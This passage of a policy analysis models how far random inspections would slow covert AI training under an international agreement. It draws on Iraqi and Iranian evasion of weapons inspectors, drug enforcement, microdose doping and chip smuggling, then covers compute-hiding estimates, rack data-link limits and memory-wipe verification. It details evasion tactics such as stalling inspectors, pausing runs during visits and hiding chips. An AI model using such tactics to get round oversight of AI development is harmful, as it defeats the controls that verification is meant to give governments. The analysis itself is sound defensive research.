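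At the end of May, Husayn Kamil, the official in charge of the program, ordered his staff to collect any equipment and documents that would reveal violations. The staff moved these to various hiding places. Inspectors traced some of the equipment to an army barracks at Abu Ghraib. According to the United Nations' *Field Coverage*, Iraq turned the inspectors away on June 23 and 25, and when it let them in on June 26, the equipment was gone.

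A few days later, the inspectors drove to another camp, at Fallujah. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that their leader, David Kay, announced the inspection only when they arrived. Guards refused to admit them, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with equipment, some of it uncovered because the crews had left in a hurry. On July 7, Iraq admitted to the enrichment program. Most of the equipment was buried at sites across the desert. Crews had tried to blow some of it up, but the magnets were too thick.

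A declassified report on missile inspections, released by the U.S. Department of Defense (1997), accuses Iraq of playing "a massive shell game with their assets". Moving the assets took trucks, crews and several weeks of work. It probably did not slow enrichment, because bombing had largely destroyed the calutron plants months earlier, leaving no production to interrupt. The best-known chase in the history of inspections therefore shows how hard an evader will work to avoid discovery, but provides almost no evidence of how much a running program would lose.

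The centrifuge program offers better evidence of lost progress. As soon as the war ended, its engineers resumed work on a test assembly of 50 machines. They stopped when the Security Council adopted the resolution, before any inspector had arrived, and an Iraqi committee decided to strip their two sites and hide the equipment. Bombing can't explain the timing, because coalition forces had neither found nor attacked the main centrifuge research site. But an evader that paused a training run would resume it between visits, and the engineers did not resume their work. The investigators judged that centrifuge development essentially ended in 1991, which looks more like deterrence than a slowdown caused by evading inspections.

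### Separating inspections from bombs and sanctions

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it decayed afterward. Its report gives different causes for different losses.

| What Iraq lost | Cause |
|---|---|
| Calutron plant at Tarmiya | Bombing destroyed 70 to 80 percent of the equipment in one building, by an Iraqi engineer's estimate, and inspectors supervised the destruction of more |
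| Uranium extraction plant at Al Qaim | Bombing |
| Weapons development site at Al Athir | Bombing damaged it, and the IAEA destroyed it in 1992 |
| Uranium mine at Abu Skhair | Inspectors closed and sealed it |
| Machine for winding carbon-fiber centrifuge parts | Sanctions stopped the delivery in 1990 |
| Ability to shape metal tubes for centrifuges | Inspections, and Iraq's mishandling of the machines while protecting them from possible air strikes |

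Only the last row includes a loss from evasion, since moving the machines around helped to ruin them. But Iraq moved them to protect them from aircraft rather than from inspectors. In the other rows, inspectors slowed Iraq by destroying or closing what they found.

UN inspectors worked in Iraq from 1991 until December 1998, when they withdrew as the United States and Britain launched air strikes, and the country was then largely uninspected until 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2004). If avoiding inspectors had been slowing Iraq's weapons programs, those programs should have sped up after 1998.

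Missile development did speed up after the inspectors left. Iraq was allowed missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometers, but it then drew up designs for ballistic missiles that could fly 400 to 1,000 kilometers. The Survey Group concluded in its key findings, which begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*, that inspections had "dramatically impeded" Iraq's long-range missiles. It also found that work picked up after 1996, when Iraq accepted a UN program that let it sell oil to buy food and the government began diverting some of the money. Inspections probably slowed missile development, but the extra money makes it impossible to say by how much.

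The nuclear program did not restart even after the inspectors left, but inspections don't deserve sole credit. A former scientific adviser to Saddam said centrifuge work couldn't have restarted because the war had destroyed the equipment. Saddam also wanted relief from sanctions before he rebuilt his weapons programs, and a discovery would have endangered that relief. In the deterrence formula, inspections provided much of p, the chance of discovery, and sanctions provided much of L, the loss if caught.

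Other governments also had to keep the threat of punishment believable. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued in a chronology that the Security Council responded to Iraqi obstruction with less and less vigor after the Gulf War. *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to be a fatal mistake*, written for SIPRI by a former IAEA inspector, says there was general agreement by 1998 that Iraq's weapons programs were dead. It credits inspectors with discovering and methodically destroying them, which supports the view that inspections matter because of what they catch.

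### A weapons plant with a lawful cover

Iraq's biological weapons program is a closer match for a covert training run, because much of its equipment also had civilian uses. In 1991, Iraq chose to present Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, as a producer of biopesticide and single-cell protein. Between 1992 and 1994, while UN inspectors were working in the country, Iraq installed large fermenters at the plant and expanded its water and electricity supply. Iraq abandoned the program only in 1995, when its economy was in ruins and it feared that discovery would prevent the lifting of sanctions. It destroyed the plant under UN supervision the following year.

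That counts against any general claim that inspections slow cheating. The cover work presumably took some money and staff, but the plant's capacity still grew for years. The Survey Group says later monitoring of such facilities, up to the end of 1998, made secret use "complicated and risk laden". This comes close to describing the burden of evading inspectors, but it refers to obstacles that a new program would have met, and the investigators found no direct evidence that Iraq was planning one.

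Information was even easier to hide. Mahdi al-Ubaydi, the former head of the centrifuge program, kept documents and components at his home through the 1990s, despite many UN inspections. Iraq reassigned its nuclear scientists to other military and industrial work, partly to keep their skills for a future program, and stopped them from leaving the country, but their expertise still faded.

Iraq's secrecy also continued to burden it after it had given up the weapons. It hid some long-range missiles from inspectors and then, by its own later account, secretly destroyed them by the end of 1991. When it admitted this in 1995, the UN couldn't verify the claim and made its inspections more intrusive. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of the missiles, so the tougher inspections burdened Iraq when it no longer had a weapons program to slow.

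### Iran cleans up before the visit

Iran has also altered suspected sites before inspectors could examine them, according to IAEA reports. In 2003, inspectors waited months for permission to take samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. When they got it in August, they found that Iran had considerably modified the premises. Their samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. At Lavizan-Shian, another site in Tehran, Iran razed the buildings before inspectors arrived in June 2004. The inspectors found no nuclear material, but the IAEA cautioned that the demolition would have made it very difficult to detect.

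The longest wait was at Parchin, a military complex where the IAEA suspected Iran of having tested explosives for a nuclear weapon. In early 2012 the agency asked to see a particular building, and it got access in September 2015. Satellite images taken in between showed demolition, earth-moving and reconstruction. In its final assessment that December, the IAEA said these activities had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

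Demolishing buildings and moving earth take money and labor, but there is little sign that this slowed Iran. It had already moved its centrifuge research from Kalaye to its plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's 2015 assessment found no credible signs of work on a nuclear weapon after 2009, so the activity at Parchin would have covered up past work. The inspections were also not random, since Iran knew for months or years which building the inspectors wanted to see. The case is better evidence of how much long notice helps an evader than of how much a surprise visit would hinder one.

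### The tax on drug dealers

The best-developed theory of enforcement as a tax comes from research on illegal drugs. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) explains the reasoning of a 1986 article by Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman. Drug dealers want compensation for seized goods and the risk of prison, just as miners and deep-sea divers earn more than people doing similar work in safer places. Dealers pass the cost on to their customers, so enforcement raises the price of drugs even though most sales go undetected.

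Suppose a street dealer wants an extra $6,000 a year to accept the risk of prison. If he sells 500 grams a year, that adds $12 to the price of a gram. A smuggler might want $600,000 for a much greater risk, but if he moves 500 kilograms, that adds only $1.20 a gram. This is one reason Reuter and Kleiman, in *Risks and Prices* (1986), expected tougher enforcement against importers to have only a modest effect on retail prices.

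Cocaine prices in the United States fell when tougher enforcement was expected to raise them. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. Over the same period, the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by three-quarters. Most of the decline came in the 1980s, while the market was expanding, but the price fell by about another quarter between 2000 and 2007. Caulkins and Reuter argue that the paradox remains even after allowing for changes in demand and the size of the market.

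The theory that enforcement keeps prices higher than they would otherwise be could still be right. In *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, Pollack and Reuter (2014) find that prohibition itself raises prices far above their likely level in a legal market. They find little evidence that a greater risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices further, though they warn that the few available studies have serious weaknesses. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that modest enforcement may bring most of the benefits of prohibition. Aziani (2026) draws the same lesson from Reuter's research overall.

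Caulkins and Reuter also think enforcement is better at preventing a mass market than at shrinking one. A new drug has few sellers and a high price, and enforcement may keep it that way. Once there are many users and sellers, the price may settle at a low level that the police can hardly change. They acknowledge this is hard to test, because a market that never formed leaves no data.

The effect of enforcement also depends on which costs it raises. In the countries that produce them, drugs sell for 1 to 2 percent of their retail price in rich countries. If enforcement there raised prices fivefold and dealers passed on the increase dollar for dollar, the retail price would rise by only 4 to 8 percent. Likewise, doubling the price of an item that makes up 2 percent of a covert training run's budget adds only 2 percent to the total.

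Much of the drug tax compensates dealers for the expected penalty, p × L, rather than for evasion cost as defined here. A dealer who charges more because he might go to prison hasn't lost any time or product by hiding. The price record is therefore indirect evidence about evasion cost. It does show that a theory can be right that a burden exists even when more enforcement doesn't have the expected effect.

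### Smaller doses in sport

Doping tests are much closer to random inspections, because testers can arrive unannounced at an athlete's home or training camp. An athlete who takes less of a drug is less likely to fail a test. If unannounced testing leads athletes who dope to use smaller doses, it reduces the benefit of cheating even when it catches no one.

Endurance athletes have often used EPO, a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen. Since 2008, professional cycling has kept a biological passport for each rider, a record of blood measurements that can reveal suspicious changes. The Cycling Independent Reform Commission, which the sport's governing body set up to investigate doping, reported in 2015 that riders had responded by taking very small doses. Witnesses estimated that these doses improved performance by 3 to 5 percent, compared with 10 to 15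 percent when riders used EPO more freely.

If those figures are right, doping became about two-thirds less valuable to riders who never failed a test. Of the cases in this section, this one comes closest to showing what the evasion-cost argument predicts. But the figures come from interviews, and cycling had changed in other ways. Laboratories could detect EPO in urine from about 2000, and a series of scandals had made sponsors and teams more cautious.

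An experiment also suggests that small doses can have a large effect. In *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping*, Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011) gave ten volunteers EPO injections twice a week for up to 12 weeks. The volunteers' total hemoglobin, the substance in blood that carries oxygen, rose by 10 percent, about as much as from a transfusion of two bags of blood. The passport software didn't flag any of them during the injections. The passport may have stopped athletes from taking the largest doses, but they could still have gained a substantial advantage from smaller ones.

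It is also unclear whether many athletes stopped doping. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020) estimated from blood samples that 18 percent of competitors at the 2011 world athletics championships had doped their blood, and 15 percent at the 2013 championships, after the sport had introduced the passport. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The cycling commission also reported that testers did not normally visit between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., and that riders were confident a small dose taken in the evening would be undetectable by morning. An inspection lottery that excluded certain hours would give covert AI developers a similar safe period every day.

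### What smuggled chips cost

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing capacity. Public allegations account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, so much of the estimate depends on how much smuggling went unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

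Chip smuggling grew as restrictions tightened. Epoch AI's median estimate rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to new restrictions, which gave buyers more incentive to smuggle. Evaders clearly faced a cost in both years, but they still tripled their purchases.

The premium buyers paid has varied widely. The table compares the two deals with the manufacturer's price given by Epoch AI. The 2026 prices, described in the previous section, are compared with an American price of $500,000 to $600,000 for an eight-chip B300 server.

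| Date | Hardware | Price in China | Multiple of the ordinary price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in August 2024 | about 2,000 H100s | $103 million | about 2 |
| 2024 or 2025 | 4,800 H100s | $230 million | 1.3 |
| June 2026 | one B300 system | $1.1 million | about 2 |
| November 2026 | one B300 server | $3 million to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |

The June price was reportedly double the price six months earlier, which implies about $550,000 at the end of 2025. That is barely more than the American price, although smuggling was well established by then. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. A Chinese developer could therefore have trained a model on rented chips without paying extra, even while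 others were paying twice the usual price to own them.

Little of the premium comes from inspections. The price rises of 2026 had other causes, as the previous section explained, and on-site checks are rare in the record. In one case, a broker known as William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s, large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the chips among those smugglers diverted.

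Another check, of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, did find a discrepancy. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unexplained. No court has established that these chips went to China, and Epoch AI's estimate includes the possibility that none did. Even so, the gap shows that counting chips can help expose an evader that moves its hardware.

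The premium buyers pay is also income for smugglers, and high prices attract more people into the business. CNAS estimates that three reported cases earned smugglers about $140 million, compared with the $55 million yearly enforcement budget of the American agency responsible for export controls. By 2024, the Wall Street Journal had counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online. Leaving a chip idle during an inspection has no such side effect, because nobody earns anything from the lost time.

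### What carries over to AI training

Iraq's experience shows that a surprise visit achieves little if the host can keep inspectors waiting. The Iraqis needed no more than three days to clear Abu Ghraib of equipment that filled dozens of trucks, and at Fallujah they began driving it away while the inspectors argued at the gate. An AI developer would not need to truck anything away. If it can clear its site of evidence in a few hours, a long argument at the gate would give it enough time to do so, and there would be no convoy for anyone to photograph. An AI agreement would therefore have to treat a delay at the gate as seriously as a refusal.

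A paused training run would avoid some of the losses Iraq suffered. Calutron magnets and machine tools can break when people bury them or move them repeatedly, but a checkpoint remains usable however often the evader stops training. It is more like the centrifuge documents in al-Ubaydi's house than the magnets in the desert. Enrichment also leaves uranium dust that can survive a renovation, as it did at Kalaye in Iran. Inspectors would find no comparable trace of an ordinary AI chip's use unless they had a log or another record of it.

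Long interruptions may do damage that short ones don't. Iraq's scientists lost some of their expertise over years in other jobs, and an AI team that had to disband would probably lose much of its advantage too. A team that paused for two days wouldn't forget anything. The decay of Iraq's program is therefore weak support for adding a few visits a year, but better support for measures that could stop covert training for several years.

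The work that an agreement permits can also keep an evader ready to cheat. Iraq was allowed to build short-range missiles, which kept its engineers employed and much of its industry intact, and a biopesticide business provided cover for its bioweapons plant at Al Hakam. An operator that used the same chips for lawful work would have even better cover.

An athlete who dopes, like an evader that trains AI covertly, can adjust how much to cheat based on the risk of a test. But a smaller dose gives the athlete a smaller advantage in the next race, whereas an evader that trains more slowly can eventually reach the same result. The two-thirds fall in the benefit of doping, even if accurate, therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how much random visits would slow a training run. It would be a better guide if the evader responded by training a smaller model.

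The drug and chip markets differ from covert training in who bears the losses from enforcement. Drug dealers compete with each other and can pass their costs on to customers, and when police arrest one seller, another can take his place. An AI agreement would have to deal with a handful of governments and large companies, which could not charge customers for months of lost computing and would take much longer to replace. The failure of tougher policing to raise cocaine prices is therefore only a reason not to assume that doubling inspections would double the burden. An evader that does stop for every visit loses computing nearly in proportion to the number of days it stops.

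The advice to act before a market has formed may carry over better. A government that wants to hide a training run in 2026 can buy from dealers who already know how to find restricted chips, move them and disguise the buyer. An agreement that registered new chips as they left the factory would make it harder for those dealers to supply later runs. Random visits to declared data centers would hinder them much less.

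The punishment behind inspections may be the hardest part of the Iraqi case to reproduce. Iraq had just lost a war, couldn't sell its oil freely and faced the threat of further air strikes. The United States and China could not easily put each other in that position. A rational evader will accept disruption only if the reduction in risk is worth it, so one with less to fear than Iraq would accept less disruption before it risked getting caught and kept training.

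## How much a delay is worth

An evader that pauses for every visit still finishes its run, so the value of the delay depends on how long it lasts and what other governments can do in that time. If a run would take T months without inspections and the evader keeps a share s of its work, the run takes T/s months. Twelve two-day stops a year, which waste 8.4 percent of the work by the earlier estimate, would delay a six-month run by about 17 days. Weekly three-day stops, which waste 44 percent, would stretch it to 10.7 months. The formula assumes that the evader can't add chips or switch to a better method partway through.

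### Time to find out and respond

If informants and spies have a 3 percent chance of exposing a run each month, they will expose 17 percent of six-month runs and 28 percent of 10.7-month runs. Stretching a run from six months to 10.7 would therefore lower the penalty needed to deter the evader from 5.0 to 2.6 times what it stood to gain. A delay of 17 days would raise the chance of exposure only from 17 to 18 percent.

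A delay raises the chance of detection only through risks that continue while the chips are idle. For example, an engineer could talk to a foreign spy during a pause. But pausing doesn't give inspectors more signs of training to find in live power readings, because the run needs the same number of training days either way.

Other governments also need time to confirm a discovery, agree on what to do and act. The table gives the chance that they learn of the run early enough to do all this before it finishes, again assuming a 3 percent chance of discovery each month.

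| Time others need to respond | 6-month run | With a 17-day delay | Stretched to 10.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 18% | 28% |
| 3 months | 9% | 10% | 21% |
| 6 months | 0% | 2% | 13% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The longer delay is most useful when a response takes three to six months. If it takes a year, even a delay of nearly five months achieves nothing, because the run still finishes before anyone can stop it. Governments that agreed on their response in advance would therefore benefit more from the same inspections.

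The 17-day delay adds less than two percentage points in every row. It might matter more in a crisis, when other governments already know about the run and are trying to stop it. An exposed evader would have no reason to keep pausing, but the days it had already lost would leave it further from finishing.

### When the legal limit rises

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a fixed cap on training. A covert run that uses a hundred times the cap still exceeds it a hundredfold if it finishes five months late. If an agreement let lawful AI improve over time, a late run would lose some of its advantage.

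In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published a plan of this kind as a year-by-year story called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes it for business readers. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause training, then resume it under joint supervision in 2030. They stop raising the limit in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field.

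Suppose a covert run would put the evader 12 months ahead of a steadily rising limit. A 17-day delay would cut that lead by about 5 percent, and a 4.7-month delay would cut it by 39 percent. If the lead were only four months, the longer delay would leave the evader with a worse model than its rivals could lawfully train.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and 60 billion in 2034. A covert project that couldn't add chips would fall far behind during those years even if nobody interrupted it. Once the limit stops rising in 2035, more delays no longer put the project further behind.

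### How many chips a state could hide

The AI Futures Project estimates with 80 percent confidence that a well-executed Chinese effort could secure between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that American officials carry out the plan competently. In the version of the story where China cheats, it gets about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world total.

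Other descriptions of the plan use somewhat different numbers. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, leaving at most 1.5 percent hidden. Alexander wrote parts of the scenario but isn't listed as a co-author. Hamamoto notes that in the scenario itself, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent.

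A hidden stock of 500,000 chips is plausible, since Epoch AI thinks smugglers had probably brought more than that into China by the end of 2025. But the cheating state would have to keep the chips off every register for years, and the older ones would be wearing out.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the same rate per chip, 500,000 chips would pass the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 26 minutes and reach 10²⁸ FLOP in 180 days. The table shows how long a 10²⁸ FLOP run would take with different numbers of hidden chips, if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster.

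| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | No interruptions | 8.4% of work lost | 44% of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 450 days | 492 days | 802 days |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 180 days | 197 days | 321 days |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 32 days | 35 days | 57 days |

The number of chips matters much more than the interruptions. An evader that had 2.8 million chips and lost 44 percent of its work would still finish long before one that had 500,000 chips and lost nothing. Finding half of the hidden chips would slow the run slightly more than stopping it for three days every week.

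Random visits to declared sites wouldn't interrupt the hidden chips unless the evader stopped them whenever inspectors were nearby. Here, the visits mainly help by discouraging the evader from using declared chips as well. Secretly borrowing 1% of the 200 million declared chips would give it two million more, four times as many as the hidden project has in the scenario.

### A covert project that takes ten years

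Developing a much more capable AI system takes more than a single training run. The developer also has to test ideas, train a series of models and run many copies of them to help with research. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That is slower than in the version of the scenario where countries race, in which leading developers go from AI that can automate coding to superintelligence in about a year. A comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, apparently by a member of the team, explains that the covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. If progress depended on computing power alone, the project would need 30 years to do what those companies could do in one. A loss of 8.4 percent would lengthen that to 33 years, and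 a loss of 44 percent to 53.

The same percentage loss would delay a ten-year project much longer than a six-month run. If the ten-year project depended only on its own computing, losing 8.4 percent of its work would delay it by 11 months, and losing 44 percent would delay it by nearly eight years. But the longer project would also have much more time to benefit from better algorithms.

### Better algorithms shorten the delay

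An evader that keeps a share s of its computing can make up for the loss once its methods are more efficient by a factor of 1/s. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, this takes

log(1/s) / log(g) years

This is the longest delay the evader would face if it could adopt new methods as they appeared. For example, the delay is 29 days when s is 0.916 and g is 3. A six-month run would take only 17 days longer even without better methods, so the formula matters mainly for longer projects.

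The threefold rate cited by Scher and colleagues is very uncertain. An agreement that restricted research could lower it, and AI systems that did research could raise it. AI 2040 includes both possibilities. In a version where countries halt AI development, research becomes at least ten times slower, according to Hamamoto. In the racing version, an automated coder makes research five times as fast as today. The table applies those speeds to the threefold rate.

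| Pace of research | Yearly gain in efficiency | Longest delay from losing 8.4% | Longest delay from losing 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times slower | 1.12-fold | 9 months | 5 years |
| As estimated | 3-fold | 29 days | 6 months |
| Five times faster | 243-fold | 6 days | 5 weeks |

The last row is an extreme case, because researchers might run short of ideas or computing power for their experiments well before they achieved a 243-fold improvement in a year.

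The same uncertainty affects how many chips an evader needs. If the improvement is threefold each year, a run that takes 500,000 chips today would take about eight in ten years, which is below the draft agreement's registration limit. If it is 1.12-fold, the run would still take about 160,000. Alexander warns that governments could no longer verify an agreement once a dangerous system needed only the kind of hardware a university might own. By then, a loss of 8 or even 44 percent would hardly matter.

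The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this by having lawful developers improve their systems mainly with more computing power rather than better algorithms. A covert project could copy a published algorithm but would have to find its own chips. But its plan also requires developers to publish almost all their research, so the covert project would also get any new algorithms they found.

A sudden breakthrough could make these calculations wrong. Under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one reader asked whether the model allowed for a covert project that rushed to build a brainlike AI. The reply was that radical new designs that need far less computing than leading systems seem to be rare. People have long thought about brainlike designs without success, which suggests that building one is hard. That is reasonable evidence against a breakthrough in any particular year, but weaker evidence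 against one over a whole decade.

Better algorithms don't make inspections useless, but they do mean that the evader catches up sooner.

An evader that expected to lose 17 days could also catch up by starting 17 days sooner, but one in a hurry would already have started as soon as it could. Starting early is more useful to a government that sees the agreement coming and can hide chips or begin training before the inspectors arrive. A year's head start, like the one the AI Futures Project assumes for hiding chips, would be more than twice as long as the delay that weekly three-day stops would add to a six-month run.

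### Close to a threshold

A small delay can matter if it keeps a covert project from finishing before a deadline. Suppose a project begins in January 2030 and would succeed in exactly ten years. An 11-month delay would push its completion to the end of 2040, when lawful developers in the scenario are carefully moving toward superintelligence themselves. If the project had been due to finish in 2035 or 2045, the same delay would not change whether it met that deadline.

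The comment under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a chance of around 10 percent that a covert project would surpass top human experts before 2040 without being detected. Delaying the project past 2040 could help only in those cases, and a delay of a few months could be enough only if the project would otherwise have finished shortly before 2040.

A project may also be close to a threshold in ability, such as having an automated coder. Before that point, a 17-day pause loses 17 days of research. If the coder then makes research five times faster, a pause of the same length loses the equivalent of 85 days at the old speed. Other governments would have more reason to want a pause at that stage, since they would have less time to respond once the research resumed.

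All of this assumes that the agreement lasts. The same comment gives about a 50 percent chance that the agreement would dissolve or weaken significantly before 2040. If both countries went back to racing openly in 2036, it would hardly matter whether inspections had delayed a covert project from 2041 to 2042.

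## Who else pays, and whether other rules slow a cheat more cheaply

Companies that obey the agreement have to host inspectors, and governments have to pay for them. If those costs are high compared with what the evader loses, another rule might slow the covert run for less money.

### What honest operators pay

The closest precedent is the chemical industry, where inspectors enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private companies. The first seven American companies to host these visits reported costs of between $6,000 and $107,000 each, according to *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* (Brock, 2000). Brock's agency, the General Accounting Office, couldn't audit the figures, and the companies didn't all count the same things. One included a practice inspection, and another included briefing its executives on the results.

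Only one company stopped work during the visit, for safety reasons, and it counted the lost business as a cost. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) requires American companies to report each visit's costs within 90 days, preferably listing halted production separately. An AI agreement could usefully copy this rule, since computing time is probably the most expensive thing an honest operator could lose.

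The companies told Brock they had been able to protect their trade secrets. One moved unrelated barrels of chemicals to a storeroom, another covered labels on its pipes, and a third cleared sensitive information from its control-room screens. BIS, the American agency that escorts the inspectors, advises companies in *Lessons learned from industry inspections* to plan tour routes that avoid sensitive areas. Inspectors normally leave the records they review at the plant.

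Inspections may make it harder for AI companies to protect their secrets. A data center holds its owner's models and its customers' data, and inspectors may have to get close to both to learn what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff" in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state may believe that the openness needed to prove its compliance makes it less secure. An operator with a secret but lawful project might therefore pause it during a visit, just as an evader would. The operator would lose as much computing time as the evader, and inspectors couldn't treat a pause as a sign of cheating.

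Rules that protect honest companies also limit how much inspections can slow a cheat. For most types of chemical plant, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) allows at most two routine inspections a year, each lasting up to 24 or 96 hours depending on the chemicals. If an AI agreement allowed two four-day inspections a year, a cheat that paused for both would lose only about 4 percent of its work, with about 2 percent lost to the pauses and the 2 percent assumed earlier lost to staying ready.

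### What inspectors cost

An inspectorate needs travel money, rights of access and staff who can recognize forbidden training. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. For a team of four making 20 visits a year, pay would come to $16,000 to $26,000 a visit at the inspectors' rates and at least $100,000 at the engineers' rates.

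The inspectorate would also have to retain its staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the chemical weapons inspectorate already loses expertise because it limits employment to seven years. They expect AI inspection procedures to need continuous revision, whereas the chemical weapons procedures from 1997 still largely work.

Nuclear inspections give a rough idea of the total cost. The IAEA's regular operating budget for 2025 is €435.8 million. It carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Dividing one figure by the other gives about €145,000 per activity, which is probably too high because the budget also pays for work on food safety, nutrition and climate change.

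### The evader's loss and everyone else's

An honest operator can usually keep its chips working while inspectors are on site, but an evader has to stop its covert run. If an idle day at a site with 10,000 H100s costs $1 million, which is within the range given earlier, stopping for two days would cost the evader about $2 million. Hosting the same visit might cost an honest operator $100,000.

Inspectors don't know which site has the covert run, however, so they have to visit honest ones too. Let f be the share of inspected sites with a covert run, E the evader's loss per visit, H an honest operator's cost per visit and I the inspectorate's. The cost ratio, the evader's loss divided by everyone else's, is

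f × E / ((1 − f) × H + I)

Suppose, for illustration, E is $2 million, H is $100,000 and I is $150,000. If one site in 100 has a covert run, the ratio is 20,000/249,000, or 0.08, so everyone else spends about $12 for every dollar the evader loses. The table shows how the ratio changes if the evader also stops for visits to four other sites, or if every visit shuts down the whole site.

| Situation | 1 site in 100 has a covert run | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
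|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sites keep working | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Evader also stops for visits to four other sites | 0.4 | 4 | 25 |
| Every site shuts down for the visit | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

If honest sites keep working during inspections, the evader loses more than everyone else only when at least one site in eight has a covert run. If every site has to shut down, more than half would have to be cheating for the evader to lose more. A shutdown might be necessary if, for instance, inspectors had to open servers to count the chips or the operator couldn't otherwise protect its secrets.

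Visits may be worthwhile even if the ratio is below one. Other governments might be willing to spend $12 to make an evader lose $1 if they needed the time. If they would pay for the visits anyway because inspectors might detect something, the delay costs them nothing extra. But if they want visits mainly for the delay, they should compare them with other ways of slowing training.

### Rules that slow training directly

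Training a model across many racks of chips requires the racks to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Governments could therefore slow training at sites meant only to run finished models by limiting the traffic between racks. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* includes such limits in its plan, which the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

In an informal mid-2026 assessment of the plan, a self-described non-expert judges the rules by how much they would slow training and sets a target of a 1,000-fold slowdown. The target is based on the AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate, that only 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing power would escape monitoring. If training on the monitored chips were 1,000 times slower, they could do only about as much forbidden training as the hidden ones, so slowing them further would achieve little.

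The right target depends on how many chips are hidden. If 1.4 percent were hidden, the top of the AI Futures Project's range, a 70-fold slowdown would make the two amounts equal. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a hidden share of 5 percent, which would require only a 19-fold slowdown. These lower targets are not reassuring, because a larger hidden share could do much more training.

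Random visits can't come close to any of these targets. If they stopped training for three days every week, a run would take 1.8 times as long. Making it take 1,000 times as long would require pauses that left the evader only about nine hours a year to train.

**Limits on data links.** Racks in a data center usually have two networks. The first is very fast and is used for exchanging adjustments during training, and the second carries users' requests and the model's answers. The AI Futures Project proposes removing the first. The second is also fast enough for training, so the assessment suggests limiting it to 10 megabytes a second per rack. At that speed, sending one full set of adjustments for a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours.

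Developers can compress these exchanges and make them less often, so the assessment's estimated slowdown is only about tenfold. If they used the methods from Covenant-72B, the distributed training run described earlier, each rack would compute for five minutes and then spend about 50 minutes sending its results. This estimate is rough because Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of a much smaller model, and some of the assessment's figures came from a chatbot.

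A stricter limit might slow training more. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, which by the same arithmetic would slow the run by a factor of about 900. Nobody has tested training under that limit, and better methods could reduce the effect. The limit might also hurt honest users. The post estimates that a rack serving text needs about 20 kilobytes of input a second, but the mid-2026 assessment puts the traffic at a few megabytes a second, and video would need more.

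**Erasing memory.** Inspectors could require operators to erase their machines periodically and then reload only approved models. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a method in which the inspector sends a short key, and the machine uses it to calculate enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for numbers from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer. The machine can answer in time only if it has stored the numbers, which leaves no room for anything else.

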